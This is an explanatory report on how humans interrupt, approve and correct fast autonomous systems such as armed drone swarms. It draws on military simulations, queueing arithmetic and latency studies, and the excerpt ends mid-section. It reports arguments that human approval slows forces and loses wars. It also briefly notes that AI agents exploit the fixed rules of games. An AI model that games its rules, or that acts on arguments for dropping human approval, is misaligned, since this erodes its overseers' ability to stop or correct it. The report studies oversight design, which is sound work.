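# Human interruption and reversal of fast autonomous operations: timing and effects

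## What it means to interrupt a fast automated operation, and how much time there is

An interruption is any human command that stops, pauses or redirects an automated system during a task. Interrupting is difficult when the system acts faster than the person in charge of it, as missile defences, drone groups and trading programs do. Suppose a supervisor sends twelve armed drones to attack a radar station and watches them on a map display. Halfway there, the drones turn toward a line of buses on a nearby road, and she notices the error a few seconds later. Whether she can still prevent the attack depends on which command she gives and how soon it changes what the drones do.

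### The commands available

Her mildest option is to pause the group, which gives her time but doesn't settle what the drones do next. They circle where they are, using up battery, with the buses still stored as their target, until somebody tells them to resume or gives them another task. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes this kind of interruption from an emergency stop. A paused system stays active in the background and can take up the task again at once, whereas an emergency stop requires a restart, which may be slow and awkward. Herrmann's example is the automatic brake in trucks. Some drivers switch it off because it brakes for cars that merge closely in front of them, and then forget to switch it on again. He proposes that the interruption expire after a preset time, with a signal to the driver.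 This works for a brake, but armed drones whose pause ran out after thirty seconds would resume their flight toward the buses, so for a weapon it is probably safer if the pause lasts until a person ends it.

A veto blocks one action that the system is about to take and leaves everything else running. The US Marine Corps' *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025) lists a similar radio code used by US forces, CONTINUE DRY, which tells a pilot to carry on with the pass but withholds permission to release weapons. Drones under such a veto would still fly over the buses, and the software may propose the same attack on the next pass unless somebody also takes the buses off the target list.

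Redirecting the group gives it a new target or route. This deals with the buses if all twelve drones receive the message, but the group must then find the new target and form up again. Redirections and vetoes are both overrides, meaning interruptions in which the human's decision replaces the system's own. A pause is not yet an override, because the human is still deciding.

Cancelling ends the task, but its timing matters a great deal because "stop" has several meanings once a weapon is in the air. The US Marine Corps list confines ABORT to the time before weapons release. CEASE FIRE forbids further shots but lets missiles in flight continue to their targets, and CEASE ENGAGEMENT does the same for a single named target. *Multiservice Tactical Brevity Codes*, an appendix to a US Navy training textbook, defines HOLD FIRE as an emergency order that includes destroying missiles already in flight.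 Air-defence displays need a separate mark for each of these states. *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a US Department of Defense standard for display symbols, has separate symbols for cease engage, hold fire, cease fire and "engage hold", which means that an automatic engagement is waiting and could still go ahead.

A reversal cancels or inverts an earlier command that the system is already carrying out. If the supervisor had ordered the attack on the buses herself, cancelling it would be a reversal, and so would COMEBACK, the code for turning back the way they came. The drones then have to lose their speed and retrace the distance they have flown before they make any progress in the new direction. A reversal doesn't restore the fuel they have burned, and the defenders they have alerted remain alert.

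### In the loop and on the loop

What the drones do by default when the supervisor says nothing matters as much as the command itself. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human involvement by this default. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without her contribution, so the attack waits for her approval. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output by default and she can prevent or change it, so the attack goes ahead unless she acts. Baum and Laux point to the same difference between two adjacent levels on an older scale of automation. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves; at the sixth, it proceeds unless she vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

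The test applies to one function at a time. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. The drone supervisor may be in a similar position, with navigation running by default and weapon release waiting for her approval. In that case the wrong turn does not by itself hit anybody, and she can take her time refusing the release. If release is also automatic, preventing a strike depends on how quickly she intervenes. Being in the loop does not guarantee care, though. A supervisor who approves every release out of habit still meets the definition, since no weapon is released without her click.

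Military usage does not always follow this line. The US definition of an autonomous weapon, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which can select and engage targets without further input although an operator can override them. That operator is on the loop, and the definition does not specify how much time the operator must have. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 uses "human in the loop" for systems in which a human initiates the action, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. An officer who approves a strike proposed by software is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but it is not clear that the officer initiated the action.

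Baum and Laux further divide people on the loop by when they can act. In synchronous control, they watch in real time and step in before the output takes effect, while in asynchronous control, they review what has already happened and correct future behaviour. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed a civilian case in which eight university tutors read the logs of an AI learning assistant that served 159 students, and commented on at least five conversations a week. Students had read the bad answers long before the tutors found them.

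In anticipatory control, a person sets the bounds of permissible behaviour before the system acts. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which works too fast for the driver to correct, so the driver can influence it only by adjusting its sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand. They treat a setting that nobody can revisit during the system's life as design rather than anticipatory control. When an operation is this fast, people can intervene usefully only before the event, for example through the limits on time and area that the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) required for engagements.

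Baum and Laux distinguish synchronous from asynchronous control by whether a correction can come before the output takes effect, not by a fixed number of seconds. A slow review still counts as synchronous if the decision waits for it, but a quick review that comes after a missile has been launched does not. Finding out whether a supervisor is on the loop in any useful sense therefore requires timing both the intervention and the operation, as well as knowing who is assigned to supervise.

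### Counting the seconds

Tempo is the rate at which a force or system completes cycles of observing, deciding and acting. Soldiers often use the word more narrowly. The US Army defines it as speed and rhythm relative to the enemy, as quoted in The Five Coat Consulting Group's *Tempo*. *Speed of Relevance and Tempo in Multi-Domain Operations* (2026), from C2COE, NATO's centre for command and control, uses "tempo" for the higher levels of command and "speed" for sensors and shooters. The first definition is the relevant one for interruption, because the rate of these cycles determines how much the machine does while the human is still reacting.

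Intervention time runs from the event that calls for intervention, such as the drones turning, to the moment the command changes what the system does. It includes any time before somebody notices the event. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. This framework is conceptual and contains no measured times, but it helps identify where delays occur. To notice a problem, the supervisor needs the relevant sign to reach her display, and she must then pick it out and read it correctly. Deciding takes longer if she lacks the authority to act alone or has to coordinate with a colleague. When measuring time, it helps to split intervening into transmitting the command and waiting for it to take effect.

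With invented but not outlandish figures, and one action by the drone group every half second, the sum looks like this:

| Part of intervention time | Ends when | Seconds | Actions meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The supervisor sees that the turn is wrong | 3 | 6 |
| Deciding | She sends a command | 4 | 8 |
| Transmitting | The drones receive it | 1 | 2 |
| Taking effect | The drones change what they do | 2 | 4 |
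| Total | | 10 | 20 |

The group performs 20 more actions before the command takes effect, or 240 if each of the twelve drones runs its own half-second cycle.

Whether ten seconds is too long depends on the time until the action cannot be undone. If the first drone releases its weapon fifteen seconds after the wrong turn, the supervisor has five seconds to spare. If it releases after eight, she is two seconds late, even though nobody was slow. The choice of command can change this deadline. If the weapon flies for six seconds and she can destroy it in flight, as HOLD FIRE requires, the point of no return moves from release, at eight seconds, to just before impact, at fourteen, and the same ten-second intervention succeeds.

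A perfect radio link would save one second, or two actions, while halving the time for deciding would save four actions. Limiting the drones to two further actions would require the whole chain to take one second, which is less than the supervisor needs just to notice. If the drones did everything twice as fast while her ten seconds stayed the same, they would take 40 further actions, and the comfortable deadline of fifteen seconds would shrink to seven and a half. Ten seconds is presumably an average, so if her times scatter evenly around it, she would miss a ten-second deadline half the time.

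People are not always this slow. Herrmann notes that a driver parking a car by hand checks the situation and corrects the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds, an illustrative figure he did not measure. That is at least as fast as the drones in the example. But the driver is already steering and knows what she is trying to do, while the supervisor first has to work out what has gone wrong. How long the supervisor needs depends partly on the command she is considering. Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they demand, from stop-and-resume at the bottom to changes to several interdependent processes at the top. The ranking comes from theory rather than experiment. If it holds for drones, a supervisor can decide on a pause faster than on a new plan for all twelve, which is a reason to have a pause button even though a pause resolves so little.

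The time taken to decide can also include deliberate waiting. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of people supervising an exploring robot, one participant reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. This is one person's account, and a stuck robot harms nobody. At the drones' rate, waiting that long would allow 20 to 40 further actions before the supervisor sent a command.

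Time under human control is easy to confuse with intervention time, but the two are separate. *AURA* (2026) tested a civilian urban navigation system in simulation at five steps a second. It assumed that a person who took over would keep control for one, two or three seconds, or five to fifteen steps. Those seconds start once the person has control, so they don't measure how long it took to get it.

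Latency, the delay in carrying information or commands between human and system, adds to the total time twice. The picture of the turn has to reach the supervisor, so she notices the turn later, and her command then has to travel back. Experimenters can vary this delay separately from the other parts of the total.

A system can be designed to give its human supervisor more time instead of requiring a faster reaction. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) takes this approach for ships. The navigation system responds to a hazard by alerting the operator and proposing a single cautious manoeuvre, which is meant to give a human time to take over. The operator can override it at any moment. A ship can often slow down or hold its position while the operator decides what to do, but a drone already diving at a target has no equally harmless option.

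### Scripted systems and trained agents

The last two seconds in the table, between a command's arrival and a change in behaviour, depend on the machine. Part of that time is physical, since a drone needs room to turn. The rest depends on the software's policy, which is the written or learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. "If the battery falls below 20 per cent, fly home" is a small policy that anybody can read.

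In a scripted system, programmers write the responses as explicit rules or states. The Patriot air-defence missile system, as originally built, is an example. The US Army (2016) describes it as a fully automated, software-driven weapon with an automatic and a semiautomatic engagement mode. An interruption in such a system is one more input, and the system has a response to it only if a programmer wrote one. If the code has a state called "hold", an engineer can look up what the system does when it enters that state and what must happen before it can leave.

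A trained agent has a policy that it learned from data or through trial and error. For example, a drone controller might fly many thousands of simulated sorties and receive a numerical reward whenever it keeps its place in the formation. The policy is typically a neural network, a large set of adjusted numbers that turns positions and speeds into motor commands, and it has no line marked "hold" that an engineer could read. Many real machines would combine trained and scripted parts. The drones over the road might recognise vehicles with a trained network and follow scripted rules about when to turn back. The supervisor's "pause" could then reach the scripted part at once while the trained part kept identifying the buses as a target.

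## What human approval and frequent intervention cost an automated force

A drone that needs a person's approval has to wait for it, whether its software is scripted or trained. With one drone and one supervisor, the wait lasts about as long as the supervisor takes to look and decide. In a large group, each request also has to wait for those ahead of it, which can take far longer.

### Requests and reviewers

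If 50 drones each send an approval request every five minutes, 10 requests arrive a minute. A reviewer who needs 20 seconds for each one clears 3 a minute, so the backlog grows by 7 a minute and reaches 70 after ten minutes. A new request then waits about 23 minutes (70 divided by 3) for a 20-second review. If the request concerns a moving vehicle, the attached picture is useless by then.

The example assumes that the drones do other work and send more requests while earlier ones are pending. If each drone instead circles until it gets an answer, the backlog stops growing, because a waiting drone sends no new requests. The reviewer still clears 3 requests a minute, so each of the 50 drones gets an answer once every 16 minutes and 40 seconds. It works for five of those minutes and waits for the rest, so about 35 drones are circling at any moment. Fifteen drones that never had to wait would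 complete just as many approved actions, so adding more drones to this force wouldn't make it act faster.

Adding reviewers helps. Four can clear 12 requests a minute, which is enough on average, but they need spare capacity because requests tend to bunch together. If a single reviewer handles 12 drones that send 2.4 requests a minute in total, and the requests arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 40 seconds before the review begins. With 14 drones, the average wait is 2 minutes and 20 seconds. With 15, requests arrive as fast as the reviewer can clear them, and the wait has no stable average.

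The commander could also tell the reviewer to spend only six seconds on each request. One person could then just about keep up with all 50 drones, but would probably approve requests without examining them closely. Alternatively, the drones could send requests in five groups of ten. The groups would send one request a minute in total, so the reviewer could spend most of a minute on each, but a mistaken approval would release ten drones instead of one.

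### The costs reported from the SESU simulations

If the supervisor is on the loop, no queue forms, since the drones go ahead unless she steps in. How much she hampers the force then depends on how often she intervenes. The best-known claim about this comes from System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), a programme of the US Army and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). SESU simulated a future company of 200 to 300 soldiers with swarms of highly autonomous drones and ground robots. At an Army conference in 2020, a SESU expert said that the humans "constantly want to interrupt" the machines, Breaking Defense reported.

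The claim comes from an anonymous panellist, because the conference admitted reporters on condition that they named no participants. Breaking Defense doesn't give the number of runs, the number of interruptions or the win rates. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* goes further and reports that the interruptions slowed units enough to make them lose to companies with less human involvement. But the panellist quoted in both articles was making a prediction: "If we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose." It is safer to treat the defeats as unconfirmed.

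According to Breaking Defense, SESU's simulated robots could also recognise threats and targets by themselves, which AI could not yet do in the real world. If the simulated robots rarely misidentified targets, the soldiers had few mistakes to correct, and their interruptions could do little except cause delays.

Breaking Defense lists three drawbacks, the most obvious of which is delay. Sending a human a picture of the target and waiting for them to look at it and press the button takes what one panellist called "an eternity at machine speed".

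Requiring human approval also makes an automated force dependent on its network. A robot that needs permission cannot act when the link fails. To approve an action responsibly, an operator needs at least one clear picture, and often video, which requires a fast connection that an enemy can jam or trace. Heavy radio traffic can also disrupt the link. In an Army field experiment with stand-ins for its planned robotic combat vehicles, the radio traffic of an opposing brigade and a friendly battalion congested the network and made it difficult to connect robots with their operators, according to Breaking Defense (2021). Earlier trials had used only the traffic of a platoon or a company.

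In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game at RAND, a US research institute. Players fought two company-level battles between US and Russian forces, a baseline game and one with AI-enabled vehicles, under rules that allowed for jamming. Players often used robotic vehicles as bait. Remotely operated vehicles had disadvantages that an opponent could easily exploit, compared with both fully autonomous and crewed vehicles. Since humans also make the decisions in crewed vehicles, the comparison suggests that these disadvantages came more from remote operation than from human judgement.

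Two games are very few, though, and the researchers wrote the rules that determined how much harm jamming did. Jamming should affect approval less than remote operation, because approval needs the link only at the moment of decision, while remote operation needs it almost all the time.

A third drawback is the loss of unexpected tactics, because people who direct an AI closely will allow only what they could have thought of themselves. Some evidence supports part of this argument, that trained agents find plans that people miss. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes "artificial commanders" trained at the Army Research Laboratory in the strategy game StarCraft II and a military simulator. The agents learned by trial and error, without built-in expert knowledge, and significantly outperformed both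 human players and a baseline built on military doctrine.

The experiment compared agents with people and did not test what happens when people interrupt the agents. Goecks and colleagues also cite a warning from earlier RAND work that games have fixed rules, which AI agents regularly exploit. A surprising manoeuvre may therefore succeed in the simulator but fail against a real enemy. A supervisor who blocks every manoeuvre she finds strange would lose some good ideas and prevent some disasters, and none of these studies measured which effect is larger.

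### How often to ask

Experiments on replanning show the drawbacks of frequent human involvement more clearly, because their designs are published. In these experiments, one operator supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles of different kinds, which searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The operator approved a list of tasks, and the vehicles divided the work among themselves. The vehicles followed the last approved plan until she accepted a new one, but she had to approve every weapon launch.

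*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) describes an experiment with planning software that could produce a new schedule within seconds. The experimenters limited it to prompting operators every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could accept each new plan, reject it or try to change it by hand, and they could also request a new plan at any time. Rapid replanning raised their workload and made the whole system perform worse.

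This result likely occurred because each prompt to compare schedules took the operator's attention away from identifying targets and approving launches. The queue of drones cannot explain it, because the vehicles didn't stop to wait for a new plan.

*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) describes a group labelled "Consenters", who worked well with the planner and had better performance and lower workload. Operators who ignored its prompts and imposed their own rapid replans increased their workload and limited the vehicles' performance. Cooperating with the planner may not have caused the better results, because participants with video-game experience tended to cooperate more and may simply have been better at the task. About 35 per cent of participants were frustrated with the planner, and one complained that "the algorithm does its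 own thing most of the time".

One remedy for people who dislike how often a machine consults them is to let them choose the rate. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, let 29 operators set the interval between prompts anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Each operator completed three 15-minute sessions, each starting at a different one of the old intervals. An interval of 30 seconds produces about 30 prompts in a session, and one of 120 seconds produces only seven.

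| Interval at the start | Average interval over the session | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions, but the starting value still strongly influenced them. Sessions that began with faster prompting again had significantly lower system performance, so the choice of default interval affects performance even if the operator can change it afterwards. Operators who started at 120 seconds tended to shorten the interval, which lends some support to the SESU panellist. In the earlier experiment, too, operators generally could not wait that long between replans.

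The harm varied across parts of the mission. Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, also studied the adjustable prompts and found that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. A commander who cares mainly about destroying targets might accept that trade, but one who has to keep sight of unidentified vehicles probably shouldn't.

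In the thesis, Clare tried another remedy, letting operators change the planner's goals instead of approving or rejecting its plans. Across 30 participants, this made no significant difference to system performance or workload overall. Operators who could choose only one goal at a time did better on individual goals such as finding new targets, but some broke the rules of engagement, for example by destroying a target without permission.

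All of these were laboratory simulations. The 29 operators with the dial were 18 to 31 years old, and about a third had some military experience. The ranking of the intervals could easily change with real weapons, a worse planner or operators who had trained together for months. The finding that frequent consultation uses up attention will probably hold more widely than the specific numbers.

### One person and a hundred robots

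Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can, which seems surprising if every request takes up attention. They studied a November 2021 field exercise in DARPA's OFFSET programme, in which a commander wearing a virtual-reality headset sent small drones and ground robots through a mock town on a US Army base. The robots looked for printed tags that represented explosives, hostile fighters and civilians. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had more than 80 physical vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones.

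The commander managed this by giving few orders that each covered many robots. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, with tasks such as surveying the outside of a building. During the mission, a single signal could set off several tasks, software picked nearby vehicles with the right sensors, and each vehicle planned its own route. When a robot found a tag, the software looked it up in a table and triggered the response without the commander's approval. The exercise is therefore consistent with the arithmetic of the approval queue, since the robots sent hardly any requests and no queue formed. An army that insisted on approving every shot could not run a swarm this way.

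Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Only 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3 per cent, were in the range they classed as overload, but the longest unbroken period of overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. A drone group that acts every half second would take 430 actions in that time, so a commander who is rarely overloaded could still be overloaded when an urgent decision comes.

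One shift suggests that intervening early may increase workload. After a mass launch, many robots typically block one another, and the commander normally waits while they try to resolve this themselves. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander began issuing orders early to get the blocked vehicles moving. In the first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of workload estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5 per cent during the rest of the shift.

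The visitors are also a reason for caution about the workload estimates. The commander reported being close to the maximum level of stress at the start, and stress raises heart rate and breathing, which were used in the estimates. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the estimate of physical workload too high. They also don't compare how quickly the jams cleared with and without the early orders, so it is unclear whether the orders were worth the extra effort.

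The next day, the mobile network connecting the swarm kept failing for the first hour and a half of a shift, and every time the network was restarted, the team had to restart all the vehicles too.

"One person" also needs qualification, because an army would probably need more than one soldier for every hundred robots. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Other team members changed batteries, watched for safety problems and looked after the software that passed orders to the robots. A second paper from the OFFSET programme, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), describes a team with five roles. Its swarm commander followed the situation but gave the robots no direct orders, an operator turned the plan into tactics, and a "health engineer" monitored the network and the condition of individual robots.

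### The argument that human approval loses wars

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives a fuller version of the argument behind the SESU panellist's prediction of defeat. It uses the OODA loop, a common military model that divides a cycle into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but it cannot speed up a human decision in the same way. As long as a person decides, the cycle runs at human speed, and an opponent who lets the machine decide will complete many more cycles.

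Human approval limits how much automation can speed up a decision cycle. If a cycle takes 60 seconds and the human decision accounts for 20 of them, software that reduced everything else to zero would make the cycle only three times as fast. An opponent whose machine takes half a second per cycle would complete 40 cycles during that one human decision. How often such a gap decides a battle remains an open question.

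The Cipher Brief article takes its evidence from computer security, where it argues the case is easiest to make. It cites an industry tracker, the Zero Day Clock, on the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. These figures measure how fast attackers are, but they don't show that human review has caused anyone to lose a network. If an attack takes hours to arrive, a reviewer who spends ten minutes checking a repair does little harm, unless a hundred other repairs are waiting. If attacks come within a minute, as the tracker projects for 2028, ten minutes is far too long.

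The article also qualifies its thesis, accepting that people should make most military decisions, including those in planning, intelligence and logistics, and that reviewers sometimes catch errors that an AI is bad at recognising. In the remaining cases, it argues, a reviewer either repeats the AI's work and loses the time it saved, or has little reason to be there. This seems too pessimistic, because checking an answer is often much quicker than finding it. Software might search hours of video to locate a vehicle, and a person may need only a few seconds to see that it is a bus.

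In DARPA's Squad X programme, the side that decided more slowly dominated the local fight, according to the programme's manager, Philip Root. This counts against the argument's further assumption that the side with the faster cycle wins. Squad X gave small infantry units AI and robots with sensors, and set out to test whether the AI-equipped side would decide faster than its enemy. Root said they found the opposite, according to AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*. The AI-equipped side planned in great depth, with several decision points and possible courses of action. The enemy decided very quickly, but "out of necessity", because it was constantly reacting.

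Counting decisions per minute would have picked the wrong winner in Squad X. But Root gave no figures, and his side also had a better picture of the battlefield, which may explain the result even if slower decisions didn't help. Squad X also didn't test what happens when people interrupt autonomous weapons. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that the faster side generally wins. A unit that has worked out its options in advance can make fewer decisions during the fight and still act before an opponent who is improvising.

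The best reply to the argument is that a person can make decisions without taking part in every cycle. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, tested this in an earlier experiment on the same simulated search, track and destroy mission. The vehicles could plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in less than a second, swap tasks without human approval, and continue with the plan if they lost contact with the operator. The operator decided where to concentrate the search, chose which tasks to include, and approved weapons release.

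With this division of labour, human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50 per cent. The time needed to compute a search path grows exponentially with its length, so the vehicles planned only four waypoints ahead and tended to miss distant areas. Human guidance helped because a person could see an unsearched corner on the map and send a vehicle there. It added little to tasks that depended on fast and precise calculation. Better planning software might reduce the advantage, but the experiment shows that a human can improve a fast system while working more slowly than it does.

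This reply doesn't cover cases where the individual shot is the urgent decision. If ten missiles will arrive in 60 seconds, a reviewer who needs 20 seconds for each can approve only three interceptions. She could approve all ten at once, or somebody could authorise the defence beforehand, but requiring separate approvals would let most of the missiles through. The argument against human approval is hard to answer for such close, fast defence.

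How far autonomy should extend is disputed. The Cipher Brief article argues for limiting it to situations where the difference in speed is decisive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that any such limit would survive a war. Smithsonian magazine reports that he expects partial human oversight to "evaporate almost immediately" under pressure, with militaries going straight to full autonomy if they can. He proposes allowing full autonomy only for a few large systems and banning it in anti-personnel weapons. A simulation in which the interrupted side loses could influence such decisions by governments, even if its designers never tested the benefits of interruption.

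## What happens when commands arrive late

An approved command takes time to reach the drones, and the supervisor bases it on information that was already old when it appeared on her display. Because of this latency, her command may no longer fit the situation when it arrives. She may also see no effect yet, correct again, and send the drones past the course she wanted.

### Commands that answer an old situation

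If the drones fly at 30 metres a second and the link takes one second each way, they are already 30 metres past a bridge when the operator sees them over it. If she then takes four seconds to order a left turn, they start turning 180 metres past the bridge. "Turn left at the river" would work better than "turn left now" because the drones can time the turn themselves, provided they can recognise a river.

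A delay matters more when there is less time to act. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster Russian drones have cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds. For a remote operator, a two-second round-trip delay would use up a thirtieth of the minute but a third of the six seconds.

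A vehicle can also check a command against its current sensor data when the command arrives. Robotaxi companies rely on this check, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which questioned seven of the companies. Their remote workers mostly advise the car rather than drive it. Zoox told the office that its robotaxis would not act on guidance based on outdated images if the guidance conflicted with actual conditions or created a safety risk.

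In one case, however, a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The senator's office asks whether the worker was looking at an outdated picture, but doesn't establish that delay was the cause. The case still shows that the onboard check can fail. Cars tend to request help when their software can't interpret a scene, which is also when it is least able to check the answer.

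### Correcting again too soon

Suppose the drones have been flying 10 metres to the right of their planned line for some time. At every step, the supervisor looks at her display and orders a sideways correction. A simple rule describes what happens:

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k−d)

Here x(k) is the error in metres at step k, g is the share of the displayed error that she corrects, and d is the round-trip delay in steps. The next error equals the current error minus g times the error d steps ago.

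With no delay and g = 1, she corrects the full 10 metres and the drones are on the line one step later. With a delay of two steps, her first order also brings them to the line, but her display still shows them 10 metres to the right, so she orders the same correction twice more. By the time the display shows them on the line, they are 20 metres to the left of it.

| Step | No delay, g = 1 | Delay 1, g = 1 | Delay 2, g = 1 | Delay 2, g = 0.3 |
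|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | −20 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −20 | −1.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | −10 | −2.3 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −2.6 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 30 | −2.3 |
| 8 | 0 | −10 | 40 | −1.6 |

The error approaches zero from any starting point only if g is positive and below 2·sin(π/(4d+2)). Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, gives the same condition in cosine form and credits it to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. The upper limit on g is 2 without delay, 1 with a one-step delay and about 0.62 with a two-step delay. In the second case in the table, g is exactly at the limit, so the drones swing 10 metres to either side forever. In the third, g is well above 0.62, so the swings keep growing.

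With a delay of two steps, she can safely correct 30 per cent of the error at each step, although the drones overshoot the line by 2.6 metres before they settle. To keep them from crossing it at all, she would have to correct no more than 4/27 of the error, or about 15 per cent. With a delay of 20 steps, the drones would settle only if she corrected less than about 7.7 per cent of the displayed error at a time.

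She can do better by sending one full correction and then waiting until its effect appears. She could also keep track of the corrections already on their way. If the display shows a 10-metre error and she has just ordered a 10-metre correction, she sends nothing more. A predictive display accounts for these corrections by showing where the drones should be when a new command reaches them.

Real operators don't correct a fixed share of the error at fixed intervals, and real drones don't respond perfectly. The rule explains why a sensible correction can make things worse, but we can't use it to calculate how many seconds of delay a given crew can tolerate.

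### How much delay is too much

A delay of a tenth of a second can matter when someone steers continuously. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, ran 180 simulated drives in which a program steered a car from delayed camera images at about 30 kilometres an hour. With no added delay, the video took about 62 milliseconds to arrive, and all 30 drives reached the end of the route. With 75 milliseconds added, 28 of 30 did; with 150, 15; and with 225, 11. At 150 milliseconds of added delay, the car travelled less than two metres before each image arrived. The program steered by where the lane had been, so the car overshot and swung back.

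Two test conditions had almost the same total delay, about 295 milliseconds, but split it differently between video and commands. Eleven drives succeeded in one and nine in the other. This fits the rule, in which only the total delay matters. With the slowest video and 100 milliseconds added to the command link, only three of 30 drives succeeded.

The program kept the same steering settings throughout, whereas people adapt. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten volunteers steered a simulated robot by joystick with delays of up to half a second. They slowed down as the delay grew, but their accuracy still suffered. Both speed and accuracy first worsened significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Slowing down makes sense when steering a robot along a marked route, but someone chasing an enemy aircraft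 may not be able to do so.

The closest military evidence comes from a simulator study, Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (2022), in which 29 fighter pilots flew 348 dogfights against a computer-controlled opponent. The pilots often didn't notice a round-trip delay of a quarter of a second, and it made no significant difference to their scores. With longer delays, they rolled past the angle they wanted, and some ended up turning the opposite way. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, the aircraft often hit the ground.

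The score ran from −1, directly in front of the opponent, to 1, directly behind it. At 1.25 seconds, the longest delay in the main experiment, the average score fell by 0.41 in fights that began at high speed and by 0.47 in slower ones. The pilots still held the advantage, but their aircraft was better than their opponent's. In the fast fights, scores did not differ significantly between delays of half a second and one second. Thirtyacre attributes this to pilots being able to hold a steady turn in those fights, which left them less to correct.

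Delays in current systems fall on both sides of these thresholds. The robotaxi figures below are the companies' own, collected by Senator Markey's office. Waymo's *Advice not control* describes the company's figures as medians. Aurora and Tesla gave the office no figures. *Teleopit* (2026), which describes a system for controlling a humanoid robot with the operator's own movements, reports a delay timed from video recordings. The satellite range comes from a 2005 report by Thirtyacre.

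| System | Reported delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Waymo, workers in the US | 150 one way |
| Waymo, workers abroad | 250 one way |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 one way; 500 at worst |
| Nuro | 200 one way |
| Motional | 300 from car to worker; 80 back |
| Teleopit humanoid, over Wi-Fi | 50 to 150 from movement to visible response |
| Remotely piloted aircraft, by satellite | 250 to 1,000 one way |

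A round trip over the slowest satellite link in that range would take two seconds, longer than the delay at which Thirtyacre's pilots lost control. Flying by hand over such a link would be reckless in a dogfight. A similar delay would matter less for robotaxis, because a car can wait or pull over if advice arrives late.

Newer military links may be faster, but their makers publish little about them. GA-ASI's *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* claims that low-orbit satellites significantly reduce the latency of its MQ-9A drone, but gives no number. *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* (Pakhnyuk, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer flew an interceptor drone from 2,000 kilometres away in April 2026, but also gives no latency figure. Light covers that distance in about 7 milliseconds, so distance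 alone need not prevent such remote control. Most of the delay would come from processing the video and passing it through the network.

### Forty robots and a ten-second delay

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues tested a much longer delay on a swarm in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012). Each of 21 participants guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field to look for 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so it helped to keep the swarm together.

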